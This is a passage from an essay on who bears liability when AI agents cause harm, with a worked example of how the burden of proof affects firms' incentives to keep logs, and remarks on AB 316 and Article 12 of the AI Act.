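That case involved one company and a chatbot that gave information rather than taking action. Srinivasan expected that courts would have to improvise when they faced harms caused by several companies' agents. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have divided a loss among companies whose agents had worked together.

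Holding the deployer liable could bankrupt a small landlord over a large supplier's mistake, and the supplier would have little reason to improve if the landlord could never prove what happened. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects more generally that making manufacturers insure against every injury would discourage them from adding new safety features. That objection is weaker against a deployer that lets an agent act unsupervised to save money, because the deployer decides how much power the agent has.

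Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victim must still identify whose agent did the harm. Unlike the tenant, who knows who the landlord is, Services Australia did not know whose agent had entered the Medicare portal until OpenAI wrote to it. Strict liability would have been useless to it before then. A stranger harmed by an agent therefore needs some way to identify whose agent it was, but does not need a full trace of what it did.

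### When a log helps the firm that keeps it

Tesla used its car's records in its defence, telling the court that the car had given McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. One of the warnings was that the car would not brake while McGee's foot was on the accelerator. Federal investigators' findings about a fatal crash in Texas also favoured the manufacturer. They found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

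A company has to decide whether to keep logs before it knows what they will show. Suppose accidents like the frozen flat happen repeatedly, one firm is at fault each time, and full logs always identify it. The landlord and the heating company each cause 10% of these accidents, and the careless maintenance firm causes 80%. Suppose also that, without logs, tenants who must prove fault win one case in ten, and the three firms split the bill in those cases. Under another rule, the firms would split every unexplained loss.

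| Average cost per accident | Full logs | No logs, tenant must prove fault | No logs, firms split every loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | €3,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Heating company | €3,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 |
| Maintenance firm | €24,000 | €1,000 | €10,000 |

If the tenant must prove fault, all three firms, even the careful ones, save money by having no logs. If the firms instead split unexplained losses, the landlord and the heating company save €7,000 per accident by keeping logs. The maintenance firm would still prefer that nobody kept any. But once the other two can show that their agents handled the flat number correctly, the fault must lie with the maintenance firm, which then pays €24,000 on average whether or not it keeps a log.

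The figures are invented and leave out the cost of logging, the other uses of logs and the damage a lawsuit does to a firm's reputation, but they show why the burden of proof can matter more than penalties for destroying evidence. AB 316 gives firms a slight incentive to keep logs, because records make the remaining defences easier to support. But it leaves the burden of proof with the victim, so a firm that expects its victims to have no evidence can still save money by recording nothing.

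Firms may also record selectively. A company could log every warning it gave and every click by employee B, but not the alerts that its own staff ignored. Such a log would help the company blame users and employees while revealing little about management. A court could correct for this by presuming that the missing entries were unfavourable to the company, but only if it knew that they should exist. It could learn this from a legal list of required fields, but Article 12 of the AI Act has no such list for most high-risk systems.
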